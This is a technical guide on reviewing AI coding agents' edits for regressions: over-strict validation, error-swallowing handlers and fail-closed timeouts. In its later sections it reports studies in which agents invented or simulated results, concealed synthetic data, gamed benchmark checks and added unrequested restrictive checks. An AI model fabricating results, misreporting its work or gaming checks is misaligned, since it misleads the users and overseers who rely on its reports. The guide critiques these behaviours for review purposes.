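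The check looks accurate, since it lets through 99.8% of valid orders. But harmful orders are so rare that it turns away about 111 honest customers for each one it stops. A prevented loss of $500 pays for only 62 refusals at $8. The break-even false-rejection rate is

```
$9,000 / (1,000,000 × $8) = 0.1125%, or about 0.11%
```

which is about 1,125 refusals a month. If the rate stayed at 0.2%, the check would have to stop 32 harmful orders a month to pay for itself.

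The gain in this calculation should include only harm that the old version would have let through, so an order that the fraud service would have refused anyway does not count. The false-rejection rate should come from running both versions on past orders rather than from a guess, because this check would look profitable at 0.1% but not at 0.2%.

The cost of failures found later is the hardest part to estimate. It matters most for guards that hide errors, since the damage continues until somebody notices. Suppose a handler conceals a pricing fault that costs $100 a day. An error message that led to a repair on the first day would have limited the cost to $100. If the repair comes after 88 days, the median delay for the defects that Patel and colleagues studied, the fault costs $8,800, nearly the check's whole monthly gain.

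Counting a rare catastrophe can reverse the result. Suppose the same check would also stop an organised fraud that happens about once in ten years and costs $1,000,000. The chance in any one month is 1 in 120, so stopping it is worth about $8,300 a month on average. The total gain rises to about $17,300 against a cost of $16,000, which makes the guard worth keeping. If the fraud happens only once in twenty years, the guard loses money again. An owner can't tell from an ordinary month's data which estimate is right. For harm that nobody can undo, such as a death or the end of the business, the owner may reasonably require the guard regardless of the averages.

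This reasoning is easy to abuse, because almost any guard can look worthwhile if one imagines a large enough disaster. The reviewer should ask for evidence that the disaster is possible and that the guard would prevent it. Torvalds has told security developers that "not working" is a failure of security, not a success. Kernel developers very rarely accept a security fix that breaks someone's use of the kernel, and only after trying hard to find one that doesn't.

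The same search for alternatives often helps in ordinary code. If the shop sent suspicious orders to an employee instead of refusing them, the employee would review about 2,018 orders a month. At $2 each, the reviews would cost about $4,000. If the employee judged the orders correctly, the shop would keep the whole $9,000 gain, or about $5,000 after the cost of the reviews, without losing an honest customer.

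### Three verdicts

A reviewer can now place the edit in one of three categories, each of which calls for a different response.

A behaviour-preserving safeguard keeps the contract, including any unwritten terms that the reviewer has found. Suppose an agent changes `import_order` so that it repeats the price lookup once if the database connection drops, and still passes the exception to the caller if the second lookup fails. Every valid row still leads to an allowed outcome, and some rows that used to need to be retried now succeed on the first attempt. This edit is not a regression and needs only ordinary code review, though the reviewer may still reject it as clutter.

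A deliberate change breaks the old contract because someone with authority over it wants a new one. Masking addresses in the log is a deliberate change if the shop's managers have decided that privacy matters more than easy searches. Such a change needs disclosure as well as approval, so the pull request should describe which inputs or events it affects and roughly how often, what used to happen, and what will happen now. Linux developers may make a change that they know carries a small risk of regression, but they must mention the risk in its description and warn everyone involved.

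Putting a deliberate change behind a setting can make it easier to accept. Microsoft suggests that library authors do this so that users can install the new version and adapt their own code later. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions*, kernel developers sometimes add a security feature that would break a few rarely used programs but leave it off by default. Users who need those programs can keep running them, and everyone else can turn the feature on. However, developers must then test and maintain both behaviours.

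A regression breaks the contract without such approval. The reviewer should send the edit back, or revert it if it has already reached users. Torvalds recommends reverting first and rethinking later, because reverting is often the quickest fix and takes pressure off developers while they look for a better one. The agent can then often narrow the guard until it preserves behaviour, for example by catching one specific exception instead of all of them.

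A guard can have a positive net benefit and still be a regression. Suppose the stricter email check refused only 0.05% of valid orders. It would cost about $4,000 a month and gain $9,000, leaving the shop about $5,000 better off. But the shop would receive the gain, while 500 customers and the partners who sent them would bear the loss. The same customers might be refused every month if the pattern excluded a kind of address they all used. The shop may also have promised its partners to accept every order with a complete address, and it could lose a partner by breaking that promise. An agent that sees only the repository is unlikely to know about the promise, and neither the agent nor the reviewer has the authority to renegotiate it.

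Disclosing the new check also has practical benefits. Partners can correct addresses before sending them, and staff who hear from an angry customer will know where to look, rather than treating each refusal as a separate, unexplained problem.

If attackers are already exploiting the old behaviour, the owner may approve a crude guard within minutes and ask for a more precise one later. Whether an edit counts as a regression may also change with time. Torvalds makes an exception for regressions discovered only after years, when most users have come to rely on the new behaviour. By then, removing an agent's old guard could itself break something, and the reviewer has to work out the contract again from what callers do now.

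## Checking stricter input validation

When a stricter check rejects valid inputs, they are usually ones that neither the agent nor the reviewer thought of, so it helps to look for them.

Suppose the shop asks an agent to make the import more robust. The agent writes one pattern for email addresses and one for names, and starts requiring a phone number:

```python
EMAIL = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9._-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,3}")
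NAME = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z ]+")

    # inside import_order
    name = row["name"].strip()
    email = row["email"].strip().lower()
    phone = row.get("phone", "").strip()
    if not NAME.fullmatch(name) or not EMAIL.fullmatch(email) or not phone:
        raise OrderRefused("invalid customer data")
```

The email pattern allows only unaccented letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens before the "@", and the address must end in a dot and two or three letters, as in `.com`. The name pattern allows only unaccented letters and spaces. A customer named Ana Lopez who gives the address `ana@example.com` and a phone number gets her order as before.

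### Valid inputs that now fail

Each input below met the old contract. The function now raises `OrderRefused` for all of them, so the caller discards the orders.

| Input | Why the new check refuses it | Why it is valid |
|---|---|---|
| `ana+shop@example.com` | The pattern has no "+" | RFC 5322 allows "+" |
| `o'brien@example.com` | The pattern has no apostrophe | RFC 5322 allows apostrophes |
| `ana@example.international` | The ending has more than three letters | RFC 5321 sets no such limit |
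| `อีเมลทดสอบ@ยูเอทดสอบ.ไทย` | The letters are Thai | A later extension to RFC 5321 allows other scripts |
| The names `Anne-Marie O'Brien`, `José García` and `王秀英` | They contain punctuation, accents or Chinese characters | The contract accepts any name that is not empty |
| A row with no phone number | The phone number is missing | The contract requires only a name, an email address and a product |

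The two RFCs in the table are internet standards from October 2008. RFC 5322, Resnick's *Internet Message Format* (2008), allows letters, digits and 19 other characters before the "@", with single dots allowed between them. RFC 5321, Klensin's *SMTP* (2008), describes how mail servers pass messages to each other. It allows letters, digits, hyphens and dots after the "@", and its grammar has no separate rule for the part after the last dot. Replacements for both standards are awaiting publication, according to IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)*.

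A three-letter limit reflects the domain endings of the 1990s. UASG's *Celebrating 10 Years of the Universal Acceptance Steering Group* (2025) notes that newer endings include longer ones. Radix, which sells domain names with new endings, tested 145 e-commerce platforms in 2025. *Radix Releases UA Readiness Study of E-Commerce Platforms* reports that 14 of the 16 categories of platform fully accepted both short and long new endings at sign-up. An agent that writes `{2,3}` therefore brings back a fault that much of the industry has already fixed.

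The Thai address is a harder case. ICANN (2023), the organisation that coordinates domain names, uses it as an example of what software should accept, but the 2008 standard allows only unaccented Latin letters, and mail servers need the extension to handle anything else. CircleID's *ICANN Sets Guidelines to Advance Universal Acceptance of Internationalized Domains and Email* reports that 29.2% of domains have mail servers that can handle such addresses in 2026, up from 19.5% in 2021. If the shop's mail server can't, the customer won't receive a confirmation. The owner should know about that, but the old function accepted the order, and an agent has no authority to start refusing it.

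The standards can also be too permissive, because they allow some addresses that hardly anyone uses. Klensin's grammar accepts `ana@example`, which has no dot after the "@". Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, report that mail to such addresses has never worked reliably, and advise against using them. A rule that requires a dot would therefore do the shop almost no harm. Klensin and Murchison advise mail systems that only relay messages to treat other odd-looking addresses as valid unless they break the SMTP syntax. They also describe refusing "+" as a common and particularly important error.

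No standard defines a valid personal name. W3C, the body that sets web standards, warns that people who build forms and databases often don't know how much names differ between countries, and so assume too much about foreign users. An agent might try to fix the pattern by replacing it with Python's `isalpha`, which accepts letters from any script. That would allow `王秀英` but still reject names with hyphens or apostrophes. It would also reject the Indian name `प्रिया` (Priya), because Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, does not class Hindi vowel signs as letters. `import_order` only saves the name, so it doesn't need a rule about letters.

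The email pattern is strict, but it still accepts `ana@exmaple.com` because a pattern can check only the form of an address. The usual way to find out whether anyone reads mail sent to an address is to send a message and ask the customer to reply or click a link.

### Narrowing that is harder to see

The edit also adds `.lower()`, which rejects no input but changes `Ana@example.com` to `ana@example.com` before the function saves it. Under the SMTP standard, a mail system may treat these as two different mailboxes. Klensin and Murchison say that most systems ignore the difference, but that software checking user input must preserve the case. An agent that removes `+shop` from an address takes a similar risk, because only the receiving mail system determines whether the shorter address belongs to the same person. The original function also alters its input, but `strip()` only removes spaces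 from the ends, and no valid address starts or ends with a space.

Clamping, which replaces an out-of-range number with the nearest allowed one, is a more damaging change of this kind. If each row had a quantity and the agent wrote `min(quantity, 100)`, a restaurant that ordered 250 glasses would receive 100. The function would return an order number as usual, so the partner would have no reason to check the order. Refusing it would also break the contract, but the partner would know the order had failed.

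A type check can reject objects that would have worked. The original function only looks up values by label, as in `row["name"]`, which many kinds of Python object support. Suppose the caller stores failed rows in a small SQLite database and reads them back as `sqlite3.Row` objects for the next attempt. A new line that requires `row` to be a `dict`, Python's standard table of labels and values, would reject them all. The edit above has no explicit type check, but it also fails on these rows because it calls `row.get`, a method that a `dict` has and a `sqlite3.Row` lacks. Python raises an `AttributeError`, which the caller treats as a temporary failure, so it keeps retrying rows that can never succeed.

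An agent may also add code that rejects rows with unfamiliar column names. This catches misspellings, but it breaks the import when a partner's software upgrade adds a `gift_message` column. Ignoring unfamiliar columns is usually safer, but not when the column changes how the row should be handled, as `cancelled` would. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) recommends setting clear rules in advance for what a receiver does with elements it doesn't recognise. A partner can then add a column and know what will happen to it.

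A new rule can also reject data stored before the rule existed. The shop may have thousands of customer records with no phone number, because nobody asked for one at sign-up. If the program runs the new check whenever it saves a customer record, one of these customers who tries to correct a street name will get an error about a phone number. Rows that were waiting to be retried when the agent added the check have the same problem. A new rule can apply only to new records, or only to the fields that someone is changing, but the agent has to write it that way.

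### The dispute over tolerant parsing

Programmers have long disagreed about how much bad input a program should tolerate. Many of the internet's designers followed the robustness principle, which Thomson and Schinazi quote as "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". It first appeared in a 1980 specification whose author expected readers to interpret the text differently. A tolerant program could still exchange data with one built on a different reading, and many people credit the principle with much of the internet's success.

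In RFC 9413, Thomson and Schinazi accept that programs must survive faults and attacks, but they object to programs that quietly accept input that violates the specification or isn't covered by it. If one program sends slightly malformed messages and every receiver accepts them, the program's developers never learn of the mistake. More programs start to send the same malformed messages, and anyone who writes a new receiver then has to accept them too, whatever the specification says.

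An Internet Architecture Board document recommends refusing faulty input and sending an explicit error to whoever produced it. Developers of a new program then discover their mistakes early, while few others depend on them. The approach only works where people can update their software, and a refusal needs strong support in the specification, or people will write workarounds. The document also recommends finding out how many existing users a stricter check would affect before adding it, so that nobody is shut out by accident. The Board approved the document, but not unanimously, because some people doubted how widely the advice applies.

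None of this supports the agent's email pattern. The dispute is about faulty input, but `o'brien@example.com` is a valid address, so rejecting it violates the standard.

The two approaches do conflict over an address such as `ana@example..com`, where the double dot violates the grammar. The existing function saves the order, which suits a partner whose old software nobody can change, since staff can correct the address by hand. Under Thomson and Schinazi's approach, the function would refuse the order and tell the partner about the double dot. That seems better if the partner has programmers who will read the message and fix the form that let the mistake through. The owner has to decide, because `import_order` would then reject orders it now accepts.

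### Evidence that models assume ordinary inputs

AI models sometimes narrow inputs to the values they consider plausible. The clearest evidence comes from work on static analysis tools, which look for possible errors in a program without running it and raise many false alarms. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, used models to help sort 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which pointed to real bugs. For each warning, the model wrote a harness, a small program that sets up inputs and calls the suspect code. An analyser then checked whether the error could occur with those inputs. If the harness leaves out the inputs that trigger a bug, the analyser will correctly report that the harness is safe, and the bug will stay in the driver.

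One of the bugs was in an audio driver that copied values into a 16-element array. The driver refused any count above 16 but accepted negative ones. The count −(2³² − 17) passed the check, became 17 when the driver stored it in a smaller type, and made the driver write past the end of the array. A harness that allowed only the normal range of 0 to 16 would have hidden the bug.

In another case, a model gave an index its full range of values, as instructed, but then added its own check, which made the harness return before calling the driver if the index was too large. This check removed exactly the inputs that the warning was about, though a reviewer would probably have approved of it in ordinary code.

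When GPT-5.5 chose the input values and nothing checked its harnesses, the analysis dismissed 9 of the 40 real bugs. In eight of these, the harness had restricted a value too narrowly. Li and colleagues then told the model to give every number the full range of its type. That left one missed bug, which automatic checks on the harness caught. One of these checks compares the values an input can have when the harness creates it with those it can have just before the driver runs. If any values have disappeared, the harness goes back to the model for repair.

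These harnesses were not edits to working applications, so the figures don't show how often agents tighten validation in ordinary code. But a reviewer can make the same comparison for `import_order` by checking which names and addresses could reach `db.save_order` before the edit and which can reach it now.

Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025), in *TypePilot*, found the opposite fault, missing input checks. They had three older open models write short functions in the programming language Scala. None of the models' first versions rejected negative ages when calculating an average age, or a negative position in the Fibonacci sequence. When the prompt stressed safety, one model checked the Fibonacci input, but none checked the ages. They then tried a longer procedure, in which the model wrote the code, a separate call listed its weaknesses, and a final call rewrote it using Scala's type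 system. With this procedure, two of the three models produced code that rejected negative ages.

The rewritten code also refused valid inputs. One version accepted only ages from 0 to 120, which excludes Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. A function that searched for files accepted only unaccented letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens, so it could no longer look for `résumé.pdf` or `Annual report.pdf`. The paper describes this restriction as protection against hidden commands in the file name, but the original function, as printed, passed the name to the search program as a separate argument, so no command shell interpreted it. The restriction added little protection and also blocked searches such as `*.pdf`, which the search program supports.

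The missing checks and the excessive ones may have the same cause. A model that accounts only for ordinary ages may write nothing to handle −5. If it then has to write a rule, it may reject any age outside the ordinary range. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the models in *TypePilot* are weaker than current ones, but it suggests that just asking for more or fewer checks will not produce the right ones.

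### Repairing the check

Four questions help a reviewer decide what to keep of a validation edit. For `import_order`, the answers are:

1. Is this a system boundary? Yes, so this is a sensible place for a check. A second copy inside `db.save_order` would add little, and the two copies could drift apart.
2. Who already guarantees the property? If a partner makes customers confirm their address before ordering, that is better evidence than any pattern. Nobody guarantees a phone number, but nothing in the function uses one.
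3. Which real records would fail? A search of stored orders for names and addresses that don't match the patterns would answer this in minutes, and a later section describes how to replay stored records through both versions.
4. Does the caller learn why? No, "invalid customer data" covers three different faults, and a partner would have to guess that the apostrophe was the problem.

The version below checks much less and explains more:

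```python
    name = row["name"].strip()
    email = row["email"].strip()
    before, at, after = email.rpartition("@")
    if not name:
        raise OrderRefused("name is empty")
    if not at:
        raise OrderRefused("email has no @")
    if not before or not after:
        raise OrderRefused("email has nothing on one side of the @")
    if any(ord(c) < 32 or ord(c) == 127 for c in email):
        raise OrderRefused("email contains a control character")
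```

`rpartition` splits the address at its last "@", because the standards allow an earlier "@" inside quotation marks. Every row in the table of valid inputs now passes. The checks for an empty name and a missing "@" reject the same rows as the original function, but each gives its own reason.

The other two checks are new. One rejects addresses such as `ana@`, and the other rejects addresses with a control character, such as a line break, in the middle. A line break can let an attacker add extra lines to an email that the shop sends. The SMTP standard allows neither kind of address, so no customer with a working address will lose an order. But the old contract accepted any text with an "@", so the pull request should mention both checks and the owner should approve them.

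The import no longer requires a phone number. If the shop's couriers turn out to need one, the owner can ask partners to add a phone number column and agree with them on a date after which the import will reject new orders without a number.

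## Checking exception handlers and fallback values

A stricter check at least tells the caller that something went wrong. A handler that supplies a fallback value can return what looks like a normal result. In this edit, the agent has noticed that `price_of` can raise an exception, and has wrapped the call:

```python
    # inside import_order
    try:
        price = db.price_of(row["product"])
    except Exception:
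        log.warning("no price for %s", row["product"])
        price = 0
```

This breaks the contract, because the function can now save an order at a price of 0 and return its number as usual.

### An outage of ten minutes

Many shops read prices from a copy of the database and write orders to the main server, so one can fail while the other works. Suppose the copy goes down for ten minutes, during which about 230 orders arrive, at a rate of 1,000,000 calls a month. In the original function, each lookup raises an exception, the caller keeps the row, and the order goes through at the right price once the copy is back.

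With the handler, the price of each of these orders becomes 0. The function sends that price to the fraud service, where it may make a suspicious order look harmless, and then saves the order. The caller receives an order number, so it treats the import as successful and does not retry. An alert that counts failed imports does not fire, because no import has failed.

If the average order is worth $40, the shop has recorded about $9,200 too little. A normal day brings in about $1.3 million, so the day's total is only 0.7% too low and looks like slightly slow trade. The affected orders may also be hard to find later if the shop gives away free samples, because some orders then have a correct price of 0.

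The damage occurs only when the price lookup fails and `save_order` still works. If one server held both the prices and the orders, an outage would make `save_order` fail too, and the caller would retry the row as before. A test that switches off the whole database would therefore pass despite the fault. To find the fault, the test has to make only the price lookup fail.

### A misspelt table name

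The same handler does more harm when the fault is in the program rather than the database. Suppose a programmer renames the table of prices and misspells the new name in `price_of`. Without the handler, the first order fails with an error message that includes the name of the missing table. No orders go through until somebody corrects the spelling, but the caller still has every row.

With the handler, every order goes out free of charge until someone corrects the misspelt table name. The handler discards the message that gives the real cause, and the log fills with lines such as "no price for lamp-12", so staff may start by searching the catalogue for missing prices. Somebody will probably notice a day without revenue, but if the table holds only the prices of spare parts, the fault could last for months.

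Catching a narrower type of exception helps only if the database library uses different types for failures that need different handling. Python's SQLite module raises `OperationalError` both when another program has locked the database and when a table doesn't exist. A handler that catches `OperationalError` to deal with a locked database would look precise but would also hide a misspelled table name.

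### Other ways to hide a failure

`except Exception` applies the fallback to failures that nobody considered, including, in the edit above, exceptions caused by bugs in `price_of`. This weakens the postcondition: the order was always placed at the database price, but now almost any error can cause it to be placed at 0.

**Returning an empty list or null.** Suppose the import calls a function that lists a customer's earlier orders, to avoid saving the same order twice. The function is supposed to return a complete list. If it returns an empty list when the database fails, the import treats the customer as having no earlier orders and saves a duplicate. Returning `None`, Python's null value, is often less harmful because a calculation that uses it raises an exception. But the exception may occur in a distant function, and the error message will then point to the wrong place.

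**Supplying defaults for keys that must exist.** The expression `settings["tax_rate"]` raises a `KeyError` if the tax rate is missing from the shop's settings. An agent may replace it with `settings.get("tax_rate", 0)`. A function that is supposed to return a total including tax then leaves the tax out when the rate is missing, and the shop charges none. This edit contains no `try` or `except`, so a reviewer who searches for handlers will miss it.

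**Continuing a loop after a failed item.** A program that imports 1,000 rows can reasonably continue when one fails if it keeps the failed row. Otherwise, it no longer guarantees that each row ends up as an order, a refusal or an entry in the retry queue. It may import only 997 rows and still report that the file is finished.

A transaction is a group of database changes that should take effect together or not at all, but an exception handler can lead a function to make only some of them permanent. For example, `save_order` might record an order and then reduce the stock count. If a handler catches a failure in the second step and the function makes the first step permanent, the shop has sold an item without setting it aside. If the function instead raises an exception after making the order permanent, it violates the guarantee that no order exists after an exception, and the caller's retry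 creates a second order.

**Catching signals meant to stop the program.** In Python, Control-C raises `KeyboardInterrupt`, which a bare `except:` catches but `except Exception` does not. In a retry loop, a bare `except:` can prevent an operator from stopping the program normally, so they have to kill it by force, perhaps while it is saving an order.

### Why a log line is not enough

The warning in the log does not justify the agent's handler, because the calling code must immediately either retry the row or not, and it receives only an order number. The warning is useful only to people who read the log, usually after the function has returned.

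An experiment with AI agents as the callers shows how much the form of a failure matters. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks that required tools such as file readers and database queries. They made the same tool call go wrong in three ways and counted how often the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact:

| What the tool returned | Runs ending in a fabricated answer |
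|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no sign that the rest was missing | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 16.0% |

In one example, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The difference between partial data and an explicit refusal was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% versus 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% versus 33%).

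Later checks did little to make up for the missing error. Kaynar and colleagues added a second model that supervised the agent once an error had appeared. Partial data usually produced no error, and the supervisor never stepped in during 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. Telling agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, but not when the data was silently incomplete. An ordinary program is worse placed than these agents to catch the problem, because code that just adds up prices can't detect an implausible total.

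### Failures in code written by people

Programmers made these mistakes long before coding agents existed. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. It classed 48 of them as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

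Incorrect error handling caused 92% of the catastrophic failures, but only 25% of the other failures. In each of those catastrophic cases, the software had explicitly signalled the error, and the error need not have been fatal. The developers had almost always anticipated the error and written code to handle it, but the code was wrong.

A quarter of the catastrophic failures came from code that ignored the error. Yuan and colleagues count a handler that only logs an error as ignoring it, and the developers had logged the error in all but one of these failures. One such handler was in the database HBase, which divides a table's data into regions and splits any region that grows too large. When an unreliable file system made a split fail, the handler wrote "split failed" to the log and did nothing else. HBase removed the old region without creating the new ones, and the data was lost. The developers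 fixed this by retrying the split inside the handler.

Another 8% came from handlers that caught too many kinds of exception and then shut down the whole system. In the file system HDFS, each storage machine registers with a central server. The developers wanted a machine to stop if its software version was incompatible, but their handler caught `Throwable`, which in Java covers every exception and error. As a result, a brief fault in the central server brought down every storage machine. A broad handler can hide a small failure, but it can also turn one into an outage.

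In a further 23%, any test that ran the faulty handler would have exposed the mistake. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests never ran 81% of the exception-handling lines that agents had added in Python, so similar mistakes in agents' code may go unnoticed.

The researchers started from severe failures and did not see the many errors that handlers dealt with correctly, so the 92% does not mean that most handlers are wrong. Their sample also provides little evidence about wrong values like a price of 0, because only one of the 48 catastrophic failures was an incorrect result.

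### How models choose handlers

Choosing a precise handler requires knowing what can go wrong in code that may be several files away. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Java code from Android apps. Given only the lines that might fail, GPT-4o named the same exception type as the original developers in 39.2% of cases. On a separate set of 100 cases with tests that triggered the exception, 13% of its handlers passed.

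The CatchAll system gives the model three more kinds of information: which exceptions particular library calls tend to raise, the chain of function calls involved, and patterns drawn from handlers in similar code. With these, GPT-4o named the right exception type in 53.6% of cases and passed 29% of the tests. Without the information about library calls, the pass rate fell to 9%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from missing knowledge, which an agent can often look up before it writes a handler.

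In the WordPress app, for example, reading the text of a post could fail. GPT-4o on its own caught `Exception` and only printed the error. CatchAll caught the specific exception type and tried to recover by fetching the text another way. But the sample template in CatchAll's instructions logs the exception and then assigns a default value, as the price handler does. A default may be harmless for on-screen text but lose money when it replaces a price.

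The benchmark also could not test whether a model leaves an exception alone when it should, which is the decision that matters most for `import_order`. Every case came from a place where a developer had chosen to write a handler. An older method that always passed the exception on satisfied only 9% of the tests. The study's two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are also well behind current ones, and neither could explore the code as a coding agent does.

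Agents also sometimes leave out error handling that is needed. *AI builds, We Analyze* used an automatic checker on 945 build files before and after agents changed them. It found 364 new problems in 66 of the files. Missing error handling was the second most common kind, with 63 cases. Maintainers merged 61.4% of the pull requests, mostly without making any changes themselves.

Whether missing error handling is silent depends on the language. In Python, an unhandled exception stops the program. In CMake, one of the build tools in the study, the command that runs an outside program ignores that program's failure by default. Leaving out the check has the same effect as swallowing the error, and the build may package an old file as if it were new. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the language does with an unhandled failure.

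### Invented results

A price of 0 at least looks strange, but in several experiments models replaced results they could not obtain with ones that looked real. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), Claude Code carried out machine-learning research projects, and in 8 of 10 the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. In one case that the researchers traced through the logs, the agent had failed to run the experiment and generated simulated results instead. Agents did this even when instructed not to fabricate results.

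*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models data files that were empty or far too small for the task, so the only honest response was to say so. In 36 of 63 runs, the model completed the task with synthetic data, and in 13 of those it did not disclose this. Given a file with nine column headings and no rows, Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist. In another task, Qwen3.5 had no key for a service it was supposed to call, so it made up the service's reply, including a message number and usage figures, and analysed it.

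The instructions in those 63 runs forbade the model to stop or report failure. Without that pressure, models used synthetic data almost as often, in 35 of 63 runs, but concealed it in only 2. The pressure therefore mainly affected whether models disclosed the substitution. A user who tells an agent to keep going until the code works may get a fallback that is harder to spot.

Correctly formatted output is poor evidence that an agent did the work. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers. The best agent scored 92% for following the instructions on what to produce, but 21% for the accuracy of its data. Wrong formulas and failed debugging explain part of that gap, but the researchers also found agents fabricating data to satisfy the required format.

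*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) treated a `try` block with a hard-coded fallback as a warning sign in itself. Agents had to improve on published machine-learning results, and automatic checks gave a score of zero to code that contained this pattern. Several kinds of check found agents gaming the task in up to 47.9% of runs with one standard agent program. They found no gaming with another program, which used the same two models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) but explored several solutions and analysed its failures. The software around a model may therefore matter a great deal, but the paper did not measure how often its checks were wrong.

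All four experiments used research tasks, so their rates don't apply to edits to a working shop's code. The same kind of substitution could still happen there, because the caller of `import_order` checks only that it received an order number.

### When catching is right

Catching an exception is right when the program can still do what it is supposed to do. For example, if the shop stores recent prices in a temporary file as well as in the database, and the file is missing, a handler can read the price from the database. The order takes slightly longer, but the price is correct.

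Even an empty handler can be correct. Yuan and colleagues describe code that tries to convert a file path and leaves a variable null if the conversion fails. The handler does nothing, but the next line checks for null and deals with the failure. The researchers also ignored exceptions raised while a program was closing down, which are less likely to matter.

A partial result is sometimes better than none, provided nobody can mistake it for a complete one. A product page can show "price unavailable" and disable the buy button. Similarly, `import_order` could save orders marked "awaiting price" during a long outage. That would change the contract, so the owner would have to approve it. Every program that ships orders or adds up sales would also have to handle marked orders differently, or the mark would be of little use. Yang and colleagues saw a similar problem when agents admitted a limitation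 in one part of a report but left the unsupported conclusions in place elsewhere.

A broad handler also has a proper place at the outermost level of a program. A web server should catch whatever goes wrong with one visitor's request, send that visitor an error, and continue to serve the others. The program that calls `import_order` can do the same for rows:

```python
for row in rows:
    try:
        import_order(row, db, fraud, log)
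    except OrderRefused as reason:
        tell_partner(row, reason)
    except Exception:
        log.exception("import failed, keeping the row")
        keep_for_retry(row)
```

This handler catches almost every exception, but it doesn't substitute a made-up result. The row remains available, and `log.exception` records the original error and where it occurred. If someone misspells a table name, every row will fail, so the program should also alert staff when many rows fail one after another.

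### A corrected price handler

The price handler and the loop both use `except Exception`, so a reviewer can't judge them by that line. These questions separate them:

| Question | Price handler | Import loop |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code keep its promise after the failure? | No, the order has the wrong price | Yes, the row waits for another attempt |
| Could someone mistake the fallback for a real result? | Yes, free samples also cost 0 | No, there is no fallback value |
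| Why does it catch so many types? | The author did not choose one | One bad row should not stop the others |
| Could it leave work half done? | No, looking up a price changes nothing | Only if `save_order` fails to undo its own partial changes |
| Who finds out if it runs every time? | Only someone who reads the warnings | Staff, through the alert for repeated failures |

The simplest repair is to delete the handler, since the original function already met its contract. If the connection to the database often drops for a moment, a narrower handler can save some orders from having to wait:

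```python
    try:
        price = db.price_of(row["product"])
    except ConnectionError:
        log.warning("database connection lost, repeating price lookup")
        price = db.price_of(row["product"])
```

`ConnectionError` stands for the exception type that the shop's database library raises only for a lost connection. After a momentary fault, the second lookup finds the real price. During the ten-minute outage, the second lookup also fails, and because it is outside the `try` block, its exception goes to the caller, which keeps the row. A misspelt table name raises a different type of exception, which goes straight to the caller. If the database hangs without raising an exception, the handler never runs, so a time limit is needed.

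Repeating the lookup is safe because reading a price changes nothing. An agent that copied this handler to `db.save_order` could create duplicate orders, since the connection might drop after the database had saved the order but before it returned the number. The handler would have to check whether the order already existed before trying again.

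## Checking timeouts and fail-closed defaults

The repaired price handler still waits forever if the database hangs, and the call to the fraud service in `import_order` has the same weakness. An agent therefore has good reason to give that call a time limit. A timeout turns a slow answer into a failure, so the program also needs a rule for what to do next. In this edit, the agent has supplied both:

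```python
    # inside import_order
    try:
        suspicious = fraud.is_suspicious(email, price, timeout=2)
    except TimeoutError:
        suspicious = True
    if suspicious:
        raise OrderRefused("fraud check")
```

The handler correctly catches only one specific exception, but its fallback value is wrong. `True` is supposed to mean that the service flagged the order, yet the handler also uses it when the service has not answered. The caller receives the same `OrderRefused` in both cases, so it discards the row and tells the partner that the order failed a fraud check.

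### The cost of a two-second limit

Suppose 0.4% of fraud checks on legitimate orders take longer than two seconds. If the shop receives 1,000,000 orders a month and almost all are legitimate, the function now declines about 4,000 good orders a month. At the earlier estimate of $8 per refusal, that costs the shop $32,000 a month. If the service itself flags about 1,000 orders a month, four out of five refusals labelled "fraud check" will be timeouts.

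The loss grows if an order needs several checks, for example of the email address, the card and the delivery address. With three checks, each under the same limit, a good order survives only if all three finish in time:

```
share of good orders declined = 1 − (1 − 0.004)³ = 1.195%, or about 1.2%
```

This assumes the three checks are slow independently of each other. If one overloaded service handles all three, the same orders will tend to be slow in all three, and the share will be closer to 0.4%. The share cannot exceed 1.2%, three times 0.4%.

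### Why the call still needs a limit

A call that never returns delays more than one order, because the waiting program holds on to memory, a network connection and often a thread, which can do only one thing at a time. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an Amazon engineer's guide in the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that a server can run out of these resources when many requests get stuck, and recommends a timeout on every call to another machine. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* cites several studies that found missing or badly set timeouts to be a recurring cause of cloud failures.

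Suppose the shop has 20 import threads, each handling one order at a time. Orders arrive at about 23 a minute, so if the fraud service stops answering, all 20 threads will be stuck in less than a minute. The shop then can't import anything, and may need a restart even after the fraud service recovers.

The average number of stuck threads is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one waits. That average is less than one with a two-second limit and about four with a ten-second limit. During a rush at three times the normal rate, the ten-second limit would leave about 12 threads stuck. Both limits protect the server, so protecting it doesn't justify choosing the two-second limit, which declines 4,000 good orders.

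### Setting a limit from measured response times

Amazon's engineers start from the share of healthy calls that they are willing to cut off. If they accept 0.1%, they look up the 99.9th percentile of response times, the time within which 99.9% of calls finish, and use that as the limit. For the shop's fraud service, the measurements might look like this:

| Limit | Calls that finish in time | Good orders over the limit each month |
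|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | 95% | 50,000 |
| 2 seconds | 99.6% | 4,000 |
| 5 seconds | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 seconds | 99.95% | 500 |

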